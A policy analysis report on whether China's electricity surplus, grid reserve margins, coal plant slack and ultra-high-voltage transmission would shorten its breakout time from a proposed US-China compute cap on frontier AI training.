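# Does China's electricity surplus give it a faster AI breakout?

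## Breakout time and where electricity enters it

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computation a developer may use to train an AI model, or on the chips that may do the training. Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers repeatedly to improve its output. For the most capable models, called frontier models, this takes thousands of specialised chips and so many arithmetic operations that engineers write the count as a power of ten, such as 10^24 (a one followed by 24 zeros). Advocates of a cap count operations and chips because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it exists, whereas inspectors can count chips, and a large hall full of them is hard to hide.

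No government has adopted such a cap, but several proposals call for one between the United States and China. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wanted the two countries to agree to a "verified slowdown". *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends limits for a fixed period, with a way out in extraordinary circumstances. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards AI much smarter than humans as a threat to human survival.

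### The MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, a limit some models had already passed in 2025. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and smaller runs would need no approval. A separate limit of 10^23 covers further training of models that predate the agreement, since many of those are already public and no one can withdraw them.

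This works only if each side knows where the other's chips are. Each party would therefore have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility that inspectors can enter. (The H100 is an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia; 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Large data centers could stay where they are, and their owners could keep them and continue running existing models for customers. If inspectors could not tell what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. The United States and China could also limit yearly chip production, so that neither could stockpile chips to use after leaving the agreement.

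A party may leave on 12 months' notice, but during that year it would have to hand over its chip clusters or permanently disable them. Scher and colleagues admit that this might not restrain a determined state, and they cite North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons program despite sanctions. A state could also cheat without giving notice.

They use "breakout" for the moment when a party tries to build superintelligence before anyone can stop it. From here on, breakout time means the time from a state's decision to leave or break a compute cap until it has a trained model beyond the cap, even if that model is not superintelligent. Scher and colleagues address the objection that their draft makes this time too short because it leaves the chips in existence. If the parties instead decommissioned the chips and the factories that make them, a state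 might need a decade or more to rebuild. They accept the shorter time to keep today's AI in use, and they rely on inspection and enforcement to compensate. Enforcement starts with sanctions and could end, as a last resort, in military strikes on a violator's data centers.

All of those responses take time to organise. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calls the time a country has to act on a rival's secret advance the "response window", and argues that this window shrinks as each side's computing capacity grows during a pause. A short breakout time can do damage even if neither side means to break out, because each has less time to check a suspicion before it must act. Unequal breakout times are worse, because if one state could restart in a month and the other needed a year, both would know that the slower state would give up more by signing.

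### Decision, activation, training

Gan treats chips, data centers and electricity as one quantity, compute. The idea that China could break out faster depends on considering them separately, because China has a lot of electricity but comparatively few AI chips.

Breakout time begins when a government decides to leave the cap, openly or in secret. Work the state did before then doesn't count toward it, which matters a good deal for electricity. The MIRI draft limits chips, training runs and research, so a state could build power stations and substations throughout the pause without breaking a rule.

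The next stage is activation, which means getting chips powered, cooled, connected and running before training. The main jobs happen in parallel, so the slowest one determines when training can start.

**activation time = the longest of (time to power, time to a cooled building, time to install chips)**

If the power takes ten months, the building six and the chips two, activation takes ten months, and finishing the building sooner doesn't shorten it. The formula assumes that the jobs overlap completely. Activation can take longer in practice, because racks can't be installed until the hall has a roof. But a state can also start training sooner by using the first finished hall while crews complete the others.

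Chips that were running AI models for customers the day before the break already have power and cooling. Activating them might require only new software and perhaps recabling, since the MIRI draft lets inspectors keep the links between chips too slow for training. Power could be a constraint for chips that the cap has kept switched off or in storage, and for chips that the state acquires after the break.

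Then the training itself:

**training time = C / (R × u)**

C is the number of operations the run needs, R is the combined peak operations per second of all the running chips, and u is the share of that peak they achieve in practice. An H100 peaks at about 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, which trades precision for speed. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half their peak would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 operations, where the monitored range begins, and two years to reach 10^24, where the banned range begins. This is one reason for setting the threshold for undeclared clusters at 16 chips.

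Countries own many kinds of chip, so this report compares their computing capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the capacity of one H100 chip, measured in peak 8-bit operations per second, so a chip half as fast counts as 0.5 H100e. Scher and colleagues use the same chip as their unit but quote its 16-bit speed, which is half the 8-bit figure.

### Chips held and chips powered

A state cannot train on chips that it has no electricity for, and it cannot train on electricity alone. The fleet that counts toward R is therefore the smaller of two numbers:

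**running chips = the smaller of (chips held, chips that the available power can run)**

The second number is the IT power divided by the power each chip uses, including its share of what the rest of the server uses. IT power is the electricity that reaches the servers after cooling and other losses. A site that takes 130 megawatts (million watts) from the grid might deliver 100 to its servers.

A hypothetical state has 200,000 H100s, each drawing 1.5 kilowatts including its share of the server's power. It wants to do a run of 10^27 operations, and its chips achieve 40 percent of their peak speed.

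| IT power | Chips the power can run | Chips held | Chips running | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 MW | 100,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 | 146 days |
| 300 MW | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 73 days |
| 600 MW | 400,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 73 days |

Doubling the power from 150 to 300 megawatts halves the training time, but doubling it again has no effect because all the chips are already running. Similarly, more chips don't speed up training in a state short of power, because it has no electricity to run them.

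Less efficient chips raise the crossover. If every H100e drew 3 kilowatts instead of 1.5, 300 megawatts would run only half the fleet, and the state would need 600 megawatts to run all of it. Spare electricity is therefore more useful to a country with less efficient chips, but only until it has enough to run all of them.

A race between two states depends on the sum of activation and training. State A finishes before state B if

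**activation time (A) + C / (R × u) for A < activation time (B) + C / (R × u) for B**

Better access to power can shorten A's activation time, but B can still finish training first if it has a larger fleet. Suppose A starts training three months before B with a fleet a quarter the size, and both use their chips equally well. The same run then takes A four times as long, so B finishes first if its own run takes more than a month.

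### Measuring electricity

"Available power" is a slippery phrase, and much of the argument about China turns on which measure a speaker has in mind.

A watt measures the rate at which electricity flows, and a watt-hour measures an amount. A chip that draws 1.5 kilowatts for ten hours uses 15 kilowatt-hours. Yew and Wen (2026), in *China's electricity advantage in the AI race*, report that China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States. That averages about 1,210 gigawatts (billion watts) over the year's 8,760 hours. A training run draws power at every hour, but an annual total cannot show whether any was left over at a particular time, such as seven o'clock on a hot evening.

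Nameplate capacity is the most that a plant can produce under ideal conditions, in watts. Announcements about new power plants nearly always use it. A plant's capacity factor is its actual output over a period as a share of what it would produce running constantly at nameplate capacity. OpenAI's policy paper *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) gives total US nameplate capacity as 1,251 gigawatts. Yew and Wen's generation figure implies an average US output of roughly 500 gigawatts, so the capacity factor of the whole fleet is about 40 percent. The other 60 percent can't be counted as spare, because it includes solar panels at night, plants under repair, and gas turbines that run only when demand is high.

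Firm capacity is the generating capacity a grid operator can count on at the hour of highest demand. A gas plant with fuel on hand counts for nearly all of its nameplate capacity, while a solar farm without batteries may count for almost nothing if demand peaks after sunset. Reserve margin is the firm capacity above peak demand, as a percentage of peak demand. A grid with a peak of 100 gigawatts and 115 gigawatts of firm capacity has a margin of 15 percent. Operators hold that margin for breakdowns and heat waves, so not all of it is available to new data centers.

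### The "electron gap" and the case for chips

The claim that electricity favors China has prominent backers in the American AI industry. OpenAI wrote of an "Electron Gap" in *Electrons Are Destiny* in September 2025. A month later, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), wrote to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy that the United States "cannot maintain its AI advantage if the 'electron gap' with the PRC persists". His evidence was that China added 429 gigawatts of nameplate capacity in 2024 and the United States added 51. He asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts a year.

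Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds AI supercomputers, said at Davos in January 2026, "I think the limiting factor for AI deployment is fundamentally electrical power" (Fortune, 2026). He predicted that companies would soon be making "more chips than we can turn on", and Asia Times (2026) quotes him as adding "except for China". Musk expects power to become the limit outside China and chips to remain the limit inside it. Yew and Wen report that he has also predicted that China will eventually "far exceed the rest of the world" in computing power, partly because of its electricity.

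Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, compares China and the United States separately on energy, construction and chips. In *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), the transcript of an event at CSIS, a Washington think tank, he said that China has twice as much energy as the United States and that its supply is "growing straight up" while America's is flat. He also thought China builds much faster, and estimated that the United States takes about three years to go from breaking ground to a working AI supercomputer. But he called the United States "generations ahead" on chips.

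These statements are about the ordinary expansion of AI, in which a country has years to build power plants and buy chips. In a breakout, a country has to move quickly with the plants and chips it already has, so someone could be right about ordinary expansion and wrong about a breakout.

*2028* (2026), a paper by the AI company Anthropic on competition with China, names access to chips as the most important ingredient in developing AI. Anthropic grants that Chinese companies have "abundant and cheap energy" and world-class researchers, but argues that they lack the domestic computing capacity to compete. In a podcast interview, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said he expected no real trouble in scaling up American power supply. He thought that by 2030 the tightest constraint on AI computing would be ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips.

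Each of these companies has an interest in the debate. OpenAI was asking for faster permits and public financing, Nvidia wants to sell chips in China, and Anthropic campaigns for export controls that would stop those sales. Huang responds to the case for chips by arguing that China can make up for weaker ones by running more of them on its plentiful power. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, accuses him of inconsistency for claiming both that Nvidia's chips are far better and that China doesn't need them. Huang's argument could work in principle, since electricity does compensate for inefficient chips, but only if China has enough of the weaker chips.

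## How much power China has to spare

China added about 543 gigawatts of nameplate capacity in 2025, up from 429 in 2024. The 2025 addition equals more than two-fifths of total US capacity. Solar accounted for 315 gigawatts and wind for 119, according to pv magazine India's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026), which uses data from China's National Energy Administration (NEA). Both were records. The other 109 gigawatts or so were mostly coal and gas. At the end of the year, China had 3,890 gigawatts in all.

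The pace has since slowed. China added 158.7 gigawatts in the first half of 2026, with solar additions down 66 percent from a year earlier, according to Mercom India's *China’s Solar Capacity Tops 1.27 TW but Capacity Additions Drop 66%* (2026). The solar comparison is a little unfair because developers rushed to finish solar farms in early 2025, when the government was replacing fixed prices for wind and solar power with market prices. Total capacity reached 4.16 terawatts at the end of October, including 1.33 of solar and 0.71 of wind, according to the NEA's latest monthly figures in 每日经济新闻's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦，同比增长10.9%* (2026). In February, the China Electricity Council (CEC), the industry's association, forecast that the country would add more than 400 gigawatts in 2026. By late October, it had lowered that forecast to more than 350, according to 每日经济新闻's *中电联：预计2026年全年新增发电装机有望超过3.5亿千瓦*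 (2026).

The drop in solar matters less for a data center than it seems. *前三季度全国电力消费单出炉* (林, 2026) reports that China added 250 gigawatts of capacity from January to September, including 170 gigawatts of wind and solar. The other 80 gigawatts came from other kinds of plants, which China added at almost exactly the same pace as in 2025.

### What 543 gigawatts comes to on average

Chinese statistics report plant use in "utilisation hours", the number of hours a plant would have to run at full nameplate capacity to produce its annual output. Dividing by 8,760, the number of hours in a year, gives the capacity factor. The hours below come from *2026年电力行业分析* (2026), a review of the power industry by the credit-rating company Lianhe (联合资信).

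| Source | Added in 2025 | Utilisation hours, 2025 | Capacity factor | Average output of the additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 315 GW | 1,088 | 12% | 39 GW |
| Wind | 119 GW | 1,979 | 23% | 27 GW |
| Coal, gas and the rest | 109 GW | 4,147 | 47% | 52 GW |
| All | 543 GW | | 22% | 118 GW |

The third row treats all the remaining plants as coal or gas, which is roughly right. So the 543 gigawatts shrink to about 118, a little over a fifth. The same gap appears across China, where wind and solar made up 47.3 percent of capacity at the end of 2025 but only 22 percent of the year's output, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026).

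Those 118 gigawatts are not all spare either. S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026) reported that Chinese demand grew by 5 percent in 2025, to 10,368 terawatt-hours. That increase averages about 56 gigawatts over the year. A full year's output from the new wind and solar plants (66 gigawatts on average) would more than cover it, and China did not need to burn more coal. Generation from coal and gas fell by 1 percent, its first annual fall in ten years, according to The Standard's *Renewables push China's fossil-fuelled power into first annual drop in 10 years* (2026).

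Coal and gas plants run at 47 percent of capacity, largely because the grid doesn't need more power from the coal plants. If it did, the new coal and gas plants could average perhaps twice the 52 gigawatts in the table. Solar's 12 percent can't be raised on demand, because night and clouds limit it.

### Running a data center on each source

Some plants suit the constant load of a training run much better than others.

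Coal plants are well suited to powering an AI breakout because they can run at any hour and store weeks of fuel on site, but they are slow to build. CREA and GEM (2025), two research groups that track China's coal plants, trace the plants that opened in 2025 to a surge of permits in 2022 and 2023, when the authorities approved more than 100 gigawatts a year. They expected similar peaks in 2026 and 2027, which suggests that a plant takes about three years from permit to operation. According to their later count, reported in Particle News' *China's coal pipeline grows despite record renewable build, report finds* (2026), China opened 78 gigawatts of coal plants in 2025 and started building another 83. A government that decided to break a compute cap could not build a new coal plant in time, but it could use any plant it had started building three years earlier.

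Solar is the quickest to build. In February 2025 the China Photovoltaic Industry Association forecast 215 to 255 gigawatts of new solar capacity for the year, and by July it had raised this to 270 to 300. The forecast could only rise that much in five months if projects take months rather than years. But solar has a capacity factor of 12 percent, so a constant load of 100 megawatts needs about 800 megawatts of panels to match its consumption over the year, plus storage or another source of power at night.

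Batteries could supply some of the power needed on winter nights. China had 167 gigawatts of batteries and other new storage at the end of September 2026, according to an NEA briefing (国家能源局, 2026), and these could run at full power for an average of 2.6 hours. Spread over a 14-hour winter night, all of this storage would support a constant load of about 31 gigawatts, but it is already needed for other uses in the evenings.

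A wind farm usually takes a year or two to build. Its capacity factor is nearly twice that of solar, and it can generate at night. During the heat of August 2026, Beijing used solar power from Qinghai for midday air conditioning and wind power from Heilongjiang for the evening peak, according to the state broadcaster's report *全国用电负荷创新高 电力保供积极应对* (央视新闻, 2026). But a calm can last for days and can coincide with a heat wave. Utilisation hours for wind fell by 148 in 2025, which Lianhe attributes to weaker winds and to curtailment in some regions.

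Nuclear power is almost ideal for a constant load, but China has little of it to spare. Its reactors had a capacity of 62.5 gigawatts at the end of 2025, 1.6 percent of the national total, and produced about 4.4 percent of the electricity. Lianhe reports that they ran for the equivalent of 7,809 hours at full power, a capacity factor of 89 percent, so they could supply a new load only by taking power from existing users. New reactors would help, but they take five years or more to build in China, so construction would have to be well under way before the cap broke down.

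### The reserve margin without wind and solar

Commentators often put China's reserve margin at 80 to 100 percent. If that were all firm capacity, China could meet nearly twice its current peak demand without building anything.

China's highest electricity demand so far came on 7 August 2026, when the national load reached 1,557 gigawatts, according to 新华社's *全国用电负荷入夏以来第四次创历史新高* (2026). The table compares that peak with China's generating capacity at the end of 2025. Coal, gas and other thermal plants had 1,539 gigawatts of capacity, hydropower had 448 and nuclear had 62.5, for a total of about 2,050. Wind and solar had another 1,842. The table's last two rows use illustrative discounts.

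| What counts toward the peak | Capacity | Margin over 1,557 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, at nameplate | 3,891 GW | 150% |
| Everything except wind and solar, at nameplate | 2,050 GW | 32% |
| The same, with thermal and nuclear at 90% and hydropower at 65% | 1,733 GW | 11% |
| The same, plus wind and solar at 10% | 1,917 GW | 23% |

A margin of 80 percent requires wind and solar to deliver about 41 percent of their nameplate capacity at the peak hour, and a margin of 100 percent requires about 58 percent. In 2025 they delivered about 16 percent on average. They might reach 41 percent at noon on a clear, windy day, but not at eight in the evening, when the sun is down and air conditioners are still running. Hydropower and thermal plants can't be counted at full capacity either, because hydropower depends on rain and some thermal plants are always broken or under repair.

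A realistic margin is therefore between 11 and 32 percent. Plants that opened in the first half of 2026 would add about three percentage points to each of the last three rows, and storage would add several more for two or three hours. Grid operators usually want at least 15 percent, according to Bloomberg's *Goldman Sachs Warns US Grids Face Power Crunch by 2030* (2026). The third row is not quite as bad as that comparison suggests, because it already subtracts broken plants, which a reserve is partly meant to replace, but it would still leave the grid with little spare power at its worst hour.

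A breakout fleet of one million H100e, at 3 kilowatts per H100e (the less efficient case from earlier), would need 3 gigawatts of IT power and about 3.9 gigawatts from the grid, or a quarter of one percent of the national peak. The record peak of 7 August was 4.8 gigawatts above the previous one, set a few weeks earlier, and China's grid handled that increase as part of a normal hot summer. So even under the most pessimistic row of the table, the national grid could supply a load of this size, although that row does rule out hundreds of gigawatts lying idle at every hour.

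### Goldman Sachs's 400 gigawatts

The most quoted estimate of the surplus comes from Goldman Sachs. In a November 2025 note, the bank forecast that China would have about 400 gigawatts of spare capacity by 2030, roughly three times what the world's data centers would need (Murtaugh, *Goldman Sees China Power Push Giving It Edge Over US in AI*, 2025). According to Wallstreetcn's *Electricity changes the AI competition landscape!* (2025), this figure is "effective" reserve capacity at peak demand, equal to 25 percent of that peak, and Goldman expected the world's data centers to need about 120 gigawatts. Goldman also assumed that China would keep building wind, solar, coal, gas and nuclear plants at the same time.

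Goldman's forecast of a 25 percent surplus is in line with the table above and far more cautious than the claims of 80 to 100 percent, but the peak demand it implies for 2030 now looks too low. If 400 gigawatts are 25 percent of peak demand, the peak is 1,600 gigawatts, and China came within 43 gigawatts of that in August 2026. The 2026 peak was 49 gigawatts above the 2025 one, and four more years of growth at that rate would bring it to about 1,750. The surplus in 2030 would then be about 440 gigawatts if Goldman's 25 percent holds, or about 250 if its implied total effective capacity of 2,000 gigawatts (1,600 plus 400) holds instead.

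The comparison with the world's data centers has become outdated faster. By September 2026, Goldman had raised its 2030 forecast for American data centers alone from 83 to 108 gigawatts (赵, *高盛警告：AI能源需求相当于"再造一个日本"，涡轮机、变压器与政治阻力成最大瓶颈*). The NEA expects computing in China to use 800 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, which is an average of 91 gigawatts and about 6 percent of national demand (王, 2026, *从三个“新”看前三季度全国能源形势*). The two forecasts add up to about 200 gigawatts, well above the 120 that Goldman once expected for the whole world.

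Goldman also expected China's spare capacity to grow, but the CEC's forecast for 2026 implied that it would stay roughly unchanged. According to 廖 (2026), *中电联发布2026年电力供需预测报告*, the CEC expected more than 400 gigawatts of new plants to add only about 100 gigawatts of effective capacity, roughly as much as it expected peak demand to rise. Demand turned out lower than forecast because the summer was mild in much of the country, so the margin probably widened somewhat in 2026, though a hot summer could reverse that.

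In the brokerage report *电改持续深化，电力设备需求有望延续高景气*, 王 and 黄 (2026) expect 宽电量、紧电力 from 2026 to 2030, meaning plenty of electricity over the year but tight supply at the peaks. Goldman and the CEC disagree about the peaks. Hardly anyone disputes that there will be plenty over the year, and the evidence for this comes from the coal plants.

### Coal plants at half power

China's coal plants ran for 1,998 utilisation hours in the first half of 2026, 3 percent fewer than a year before and the fewest for a first half since 2021, according to Global Energy Monitor. That is a capacity factor of 46 percent. China had about 1,270 gigawatts of coal capacity at midyear, so its plants produced roughly 580 gigawatts on average. If they could average 75 percent, leaving the rest for repairs and slack hours, they would produce about 370 gigawatts more.

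Coal plants are the reserve a government would use for a sudden load, because no other source can respond in the same way. They already have turbines, grid connections and staff. *夏日经济| 7月以来全国用电负荷两度刷新历史纪录，电力保供两手抓* (陆, 2026) reports that, after years of refitting, most of them can also change their output and start or stop quickly. The refits were meant to help the grid cope with wind and solar, but they would work just as well for a data center that switches on suddenly.

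Fuel would not be a problem in a normal year. Power stations held about 210 million tonnes of coal in late October 2026, enough for 35 days, according to 凤凰网's *国家能源局：三季度煤电发电量同比连降，今冬能源电力供应有保障* (2026). A new load of 10 gigawatts, met entirely from coal, would raise coal generation by less than 2 percent and shorten the 35-day supply by less than a day.

This reserve grows each year. Coal generation fell by 4.0 percent in July 2026, 4.6 percent in August and 1.9 percent in September from a year earlier, although China had been opening coal plants at the fastest rate in a decade. Coal's share of generation dropped to 49.1 percent by the end of September, and clean energy supplied more than 80 percent of the growth in output. *Carbon Brief* had explained in *Why China is still building new coal and when it might stop* that where clean energy covers new demand, adding a coal plant mostly makes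 every coal plant run less.

The utilisation figures are an imperfect guide to how much capacity is idle. The average for all Chinese plants fell by 214 hours in the first ten months of 2026, to 2,406, but much of the fall comes from the changing mix of plants. Each new solar farm has a low capacity factor and pulls the average down even if every coal plant runs as much as before. The coal figure is a better guide, but it hides variation over the year. Plants that average 46 percent could run at 35 percent in April and 95 percent on an August evening. On the hottest days of 2026, plants ran at roughly that higher level. An NEA official, Liu Mingyang, told reporters in July that all available coal, gas and hydropower plants were running at full output, according to *今年迎峰度夏全国用电负荷三创历史新高* (刘, 2026).

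### When and where the surplus disappears

National demand in 2026 should be about 10.8 trillion kilowatt-hours, an average of 1,233 gigawatts, which is 324 gigawatts below the August peak. So in an ordinary hour China has its reserve margin plus about 300 gigawatts of plants that it needs only in extreme weather. The surplus is largest in spring and autumn and at night.

China has the least power to spare on hot evenings. Liu's two worries for the summer were extreme heat without wind and evening peaks without sunlight. Of the 400 gigawatts China had added in the year to June, he counted 110 gigawatts as coming from plants that could support the grid at such times. He thought a prolonged heat wave could push demand to about 1,600 gigawatts, which would cut the 11 percent margin in the table to 8 percent.

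That heat wave did not arrive everywhere. Total demand grew by only 1.6 percent in the third quarter, and households used 4.9 percent less electricity than a year earlier. The household decline exceeded 15 percent in Anhui, Hubei and Hunan, where the summer was cooler than the last. Officials could truthfully report that supply was ample in 2026, but the summer was not a very hard test of it. The CEC expects the coming winter to be manageable too, with local shortages possible if a broad cold wave arrives or fuel runs short.

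Spare power depends on location as much as on the weather. Before the summer peak, the NEA expected tight supply in some provinces in the east, center and south, balanced supply in the north and northeast, and a surplus in the northwest. Twenty-five provinces set records during the summer. Transfers between provinces and regions peaked at 278 gigawatts, so the grid depended heavily on long-distance lines. A province that relies on those lines may have no surplus of its own on a bad evening. Local wires can also limit supply within a province. CKGSB, a business school in Beijing, quotes an analyst who sees "a squeeze on distribution capacity" as more households buy air conditioners. Despite the national surplus, a data center near Shanghai would face very different grid conditions from one in Gansu on the same evening.

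A power shortage limited to peak hours would delay a training run only slightly. A 73-day run that stopped for three hours on each of 20 hot evenings would lose 60 hours and finish two and a half days late. A shortage lasting weeks would be far worse, and China has had one quite recently.

China had power shortages and blackouts in 2021 and 2022 even though its nameplate capacity far exceeded peak demand. According to Engineering News' *China's commissioning of coal power at 9-year high in first half* (2025), disrupted supplies and high coal prices coincided with tighter emissions standards as the economy was recovering from the first phase of the pandemic. Lianhe dates the start of the problem to the second half of 2020, when growth in Chinese coal output slowed and imports fell. Coal prices soared, and the price plants received for electricity did not keep up. The fuel supply and the incentive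 to buy fuel both failed, and more coal plants would not have fixed either.

The government responded by telling mines to produce more, giving power plants priority in long-term coal contracts, and approving the hundreds of new coal units that are now entering service. Today's surplus is largely a reaction to that scare, and it makes a repeat less likely. A repeat is still possible, because a breakout might well coincide with a crisis that disrupts coal imports or rail traffic, and most training runs last longer than the 35 days of coal in stock.

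### Plans for 2030

Estimates of how much the surplus will grow if a cap lasts for several years depend on which forecast is used and which type of power plant it covers. The government's plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for at least 2,800 gigawatts of wind and solar by the end of 2030. Reaching that from 1,842 gigawatts requires adding about 190 a year, less than half of what China added in 2025. BloombergNEF, an energy research company, expected China to add 273 gigawatts of solar in 2026 alone, and the photovoltaic association's central range was 215 to 220.

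The figures differ partly because they serve different purposes. The official target is a minimum, and planners have no reason to set one that might be missed, while BloombergNEF was predicting what developers would build. In 2025 the pessimistic forecasts were wrong, since solar beat even the top of the association's revised range. In 2026 they look closer to the truth. China added only about 130 gigawatts of solar in the first ten months and would need more than 140 in the last two to reach BloombergNEF's figure. Installations always rise in December, but not by enough to close that gap. In December 2025, developers finished over 40 gigawatts.

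For a load that runs through the night, this dispute matters less than the coal pipeline. Global Energy Monitor counted 274 gigawatts of coal plants in the pipeline in mid-2026. If China built them all and closed no old ones, they would add about 247 gigawatts of firm capacity, assuming 90 percent of nameplate is available at the peak. The 958 gigawatts of wind and solar that China needs to reach its 2030 target would add about 96 gigawatts at the 10 percent credit used in the table, but would save a great deal of coal during the rest of the year.

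## Carrying power across China

Much of China's spare generation is far from the people who use electricity. Wind, sun and coal are most plentiful in the north and west, while most demand is in the center and east. State Grid, the state-owned company that runs the grid in most of the country, describes its response in *从山西出发，我国特高压20年了，发生了哪些故事？* (2026). In the early 2000s, power stations in the center and east depended on more than 100 million tonnes of coal a year from far away, and the railways that carried it were nearly full. Northern provinces such as Shanxi had coal and wind to spare but few local customers. State Grid decided to generate more power near the mines and send it over power lines.

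China broke ground on its first ultra-high-voltage (UHV) line in Shanxi in August 2006. A line counts as UHV at 800 kilovolts or more for direct current, or 1,000 kilovolts or more for alternating current. The Shanxi line carried coal power south in the dry season and surplus hydropower north in the wet season. By 2025, a fifth of China's electricity crossed a provincial border. That was 2,124 terawatt-hours, of which 998 also crossed between regional grids, according to official figures in the business newspaper Yicai.

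### Why the voltage is so high

Current heats the wire it flows through, which wastes electricity. The loss depends on the current (I, in amperes) and the wire's resistance (R, in ohms). The current depends on the power (P) the line carries and its voltage (V).

**loss = I² × R, and I = P / V, so loss = P² × R / V²**

Doubling the voltage halves the current needed for the same power, and because the formula squares the current, the loss falls to a quarter.

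A direct-current line at ±800 kilovolts has one conductor at +800 kilovolts and another at −800 kilovolts relative to ground, so the voltage between them is 1,600 kilovolts. To carry 8 gigawatts, it needs a current of 5,000 amperes. If the two conductors had a combined resistance of 8 ohms, which is plausible for very thick cables about 1,000 kilometers long, they would lose 200 megawatts as heat, or 2.5 percent of the power. At ±400 kilovolts, the current would be 10,000 amperes and the loss 800 megawatts, or 10 percent. Reducing the loss to 2.5 percent at the lower voltage would require four times as much metal in the conductors.

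The equipment at each end also wastes some power, but the total is still small, so losses are a weak argument against running a data center in the east on western power. The bigger problem is whether a line exists and has spare capacity.

### From Shaanxi to Anhui

State Grid opened its newest UHV direct-current line on 30 June 2026. It runs 1,069 kilometers from Yan'an, in the northern province of Shaanxi, to Hefei, the capital of Anhui in the east. Like most other recent lines, it can carry 8 gigawatts.

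The power comes from 11 gigawatts of wind and solar farms and 4 gigawatts of coal plants. 750-kilovolt alternating-current lines, described in 陕西省生态环境厅's *陕北至安徽直流（陕皖直流）配套750千伏电网工程*, collect it and carry it to the Baotashan converter station. There, transformers adjust the voltage, and stacks of semiconductor switches called valves convert the alternating current to direct current. The station has 28 of these transformers, according to Power Line's *SGCC advances converter station works for ±800 kV Shaanxi–Anhui UHVDC project* (2026).

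Converting to direct current is worthwhile because alternating current constantly reverses direction, so a very long line uses part of its capacity to charge and discharge itself. Direct current avoids this and can also connect two grids that aren't synchronized. But each point where power leaves the line needs its own converter station, so this line crosses all of Henan without supplying anyone there.

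At the Hefei end, a second set of valves turns the power back into alternating current, and transformers lower the voltage to 500 kilovolts. Eight lines then carry the power to Anqing, Tongling and other parts of Anhui, as Xinhua reported when the link opened. It passes through local substations before it reaches customers.

The project cost 20.5 billion yuan, just under $3 billion. At 3 kilowatts of IT power per H100e, 8 gigawatts would run about two million H100e. That many H100s would have cost over $60 billion at 2025 prices, so the line costs about a twentieth as much as the chips it could power.

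Time is a more serious obstacle than money. The central government approved the line in February 2024 and it began operating 28 months later, but planners had already put it in a five-year plan before the approval. This was a quick project, the first to use a standardised design, and State Grid connected the Anhui section nearly three months early.

Other lines suggest that two to three years is normal. The government approved a 728-kilometer link from Shaanxi to Henan in March 2026. It is meant to start operating in 2028 and will cost 19 billion yuan, according to SMM's *Shaanxi-Henan UHV DC Project Approved, Aims for 2028 Operation* (2026). A line from Gansu to Zhejiang is more than three times as long but costs less than twice as much (35.3 billion yuan), partly because each project needs a pair of converter stations whatever its length. Construction of the Gansu line began in July 2024.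 Crews finished stringing it across the Yangtze only in October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Übertragungsprojekt schließt Verlegung der Leitungen mit großer Spannweite über Jangtse-Fluss ab* (2026).

### The network and the plan to expand it

China had 25 UHV direct-current lines in service in October 2026, according to an NEA briefing that month, which put transmission capacity at more than 340 gigawatts. At 8 gigawatts each, the 25 lines account for only about 200 gigawatts, so the total probably covers every line that carries power from west to east. State Grid had completed 44 UHV projects by November, counting both direct and alternating current, and Xinhua gives State Grid's capacity between provinces and regions as more than 380 gigawatts.

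At least three more direct-current lines were under construction that autumn. State Grid was building the one to Zhejiang and another from western Inner Mongolia to the Beijing area. China Southern Power Grid, which serves five southern provinces, was building a third from Tibet to Shenzhen, which will cost 53.2 billion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China starts building ultra-high voltage power line from Xizang* (2025).

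The government wants 15 new UHV direct-current lines in service between 2026 and 2030, starting with the Shaanxi–Anhui line, and more than 420 gigawatts of west-to-east capacity by the end of 2030. That schedule is demanding, given that State Grid launched eight such projects in nearly five years under the previous plan, according to an article on the Hunan provincial government's website. A single center tests the control and protection systems for all of State Grid's direct-current lines, and it was already running at full load in October 2025, with up to eight projects in testing at once (孙 and 李, 2025).

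China has plenty of money for transmission. State Grid plans to invest 4 trillion yuan ($574 billion) from 2026 to 2030, 40 percent more than in the previous five years, according to Oman Observer's *China grid investment to hit record $574 bn* (2026). Global Transmission's *China's power grid investment to exceed CNY5 trillion under 15th Five-Year Plan* reports that the total should exceed 5 trillion yuan once China Southern and the regional operators are included. Not all of this will go into long-distance lines. In 2025, just over half of China's grid investment went into local networks of 110 kilovolts or less, which a data center in a crowded eastern city may need more than another line from the desert.

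### Why the lines run half empty

Inner Mongolia has eight UHV lines, which can carry 48.7 gigawatts. They sent out 188.6 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 21.5 gigawatts, or 44 percent of capacity. Two lines from Gansu delivered 50.7 terawatt-hours to Hunan and Shandong between the start of 2026 and 27 August, according to Sxcoal's *Gansu UHV lines send 50+ TWh of power east in 2026* (2026). That is about 55 percent of capacity if each line can carry the usual 8 gigawatts.

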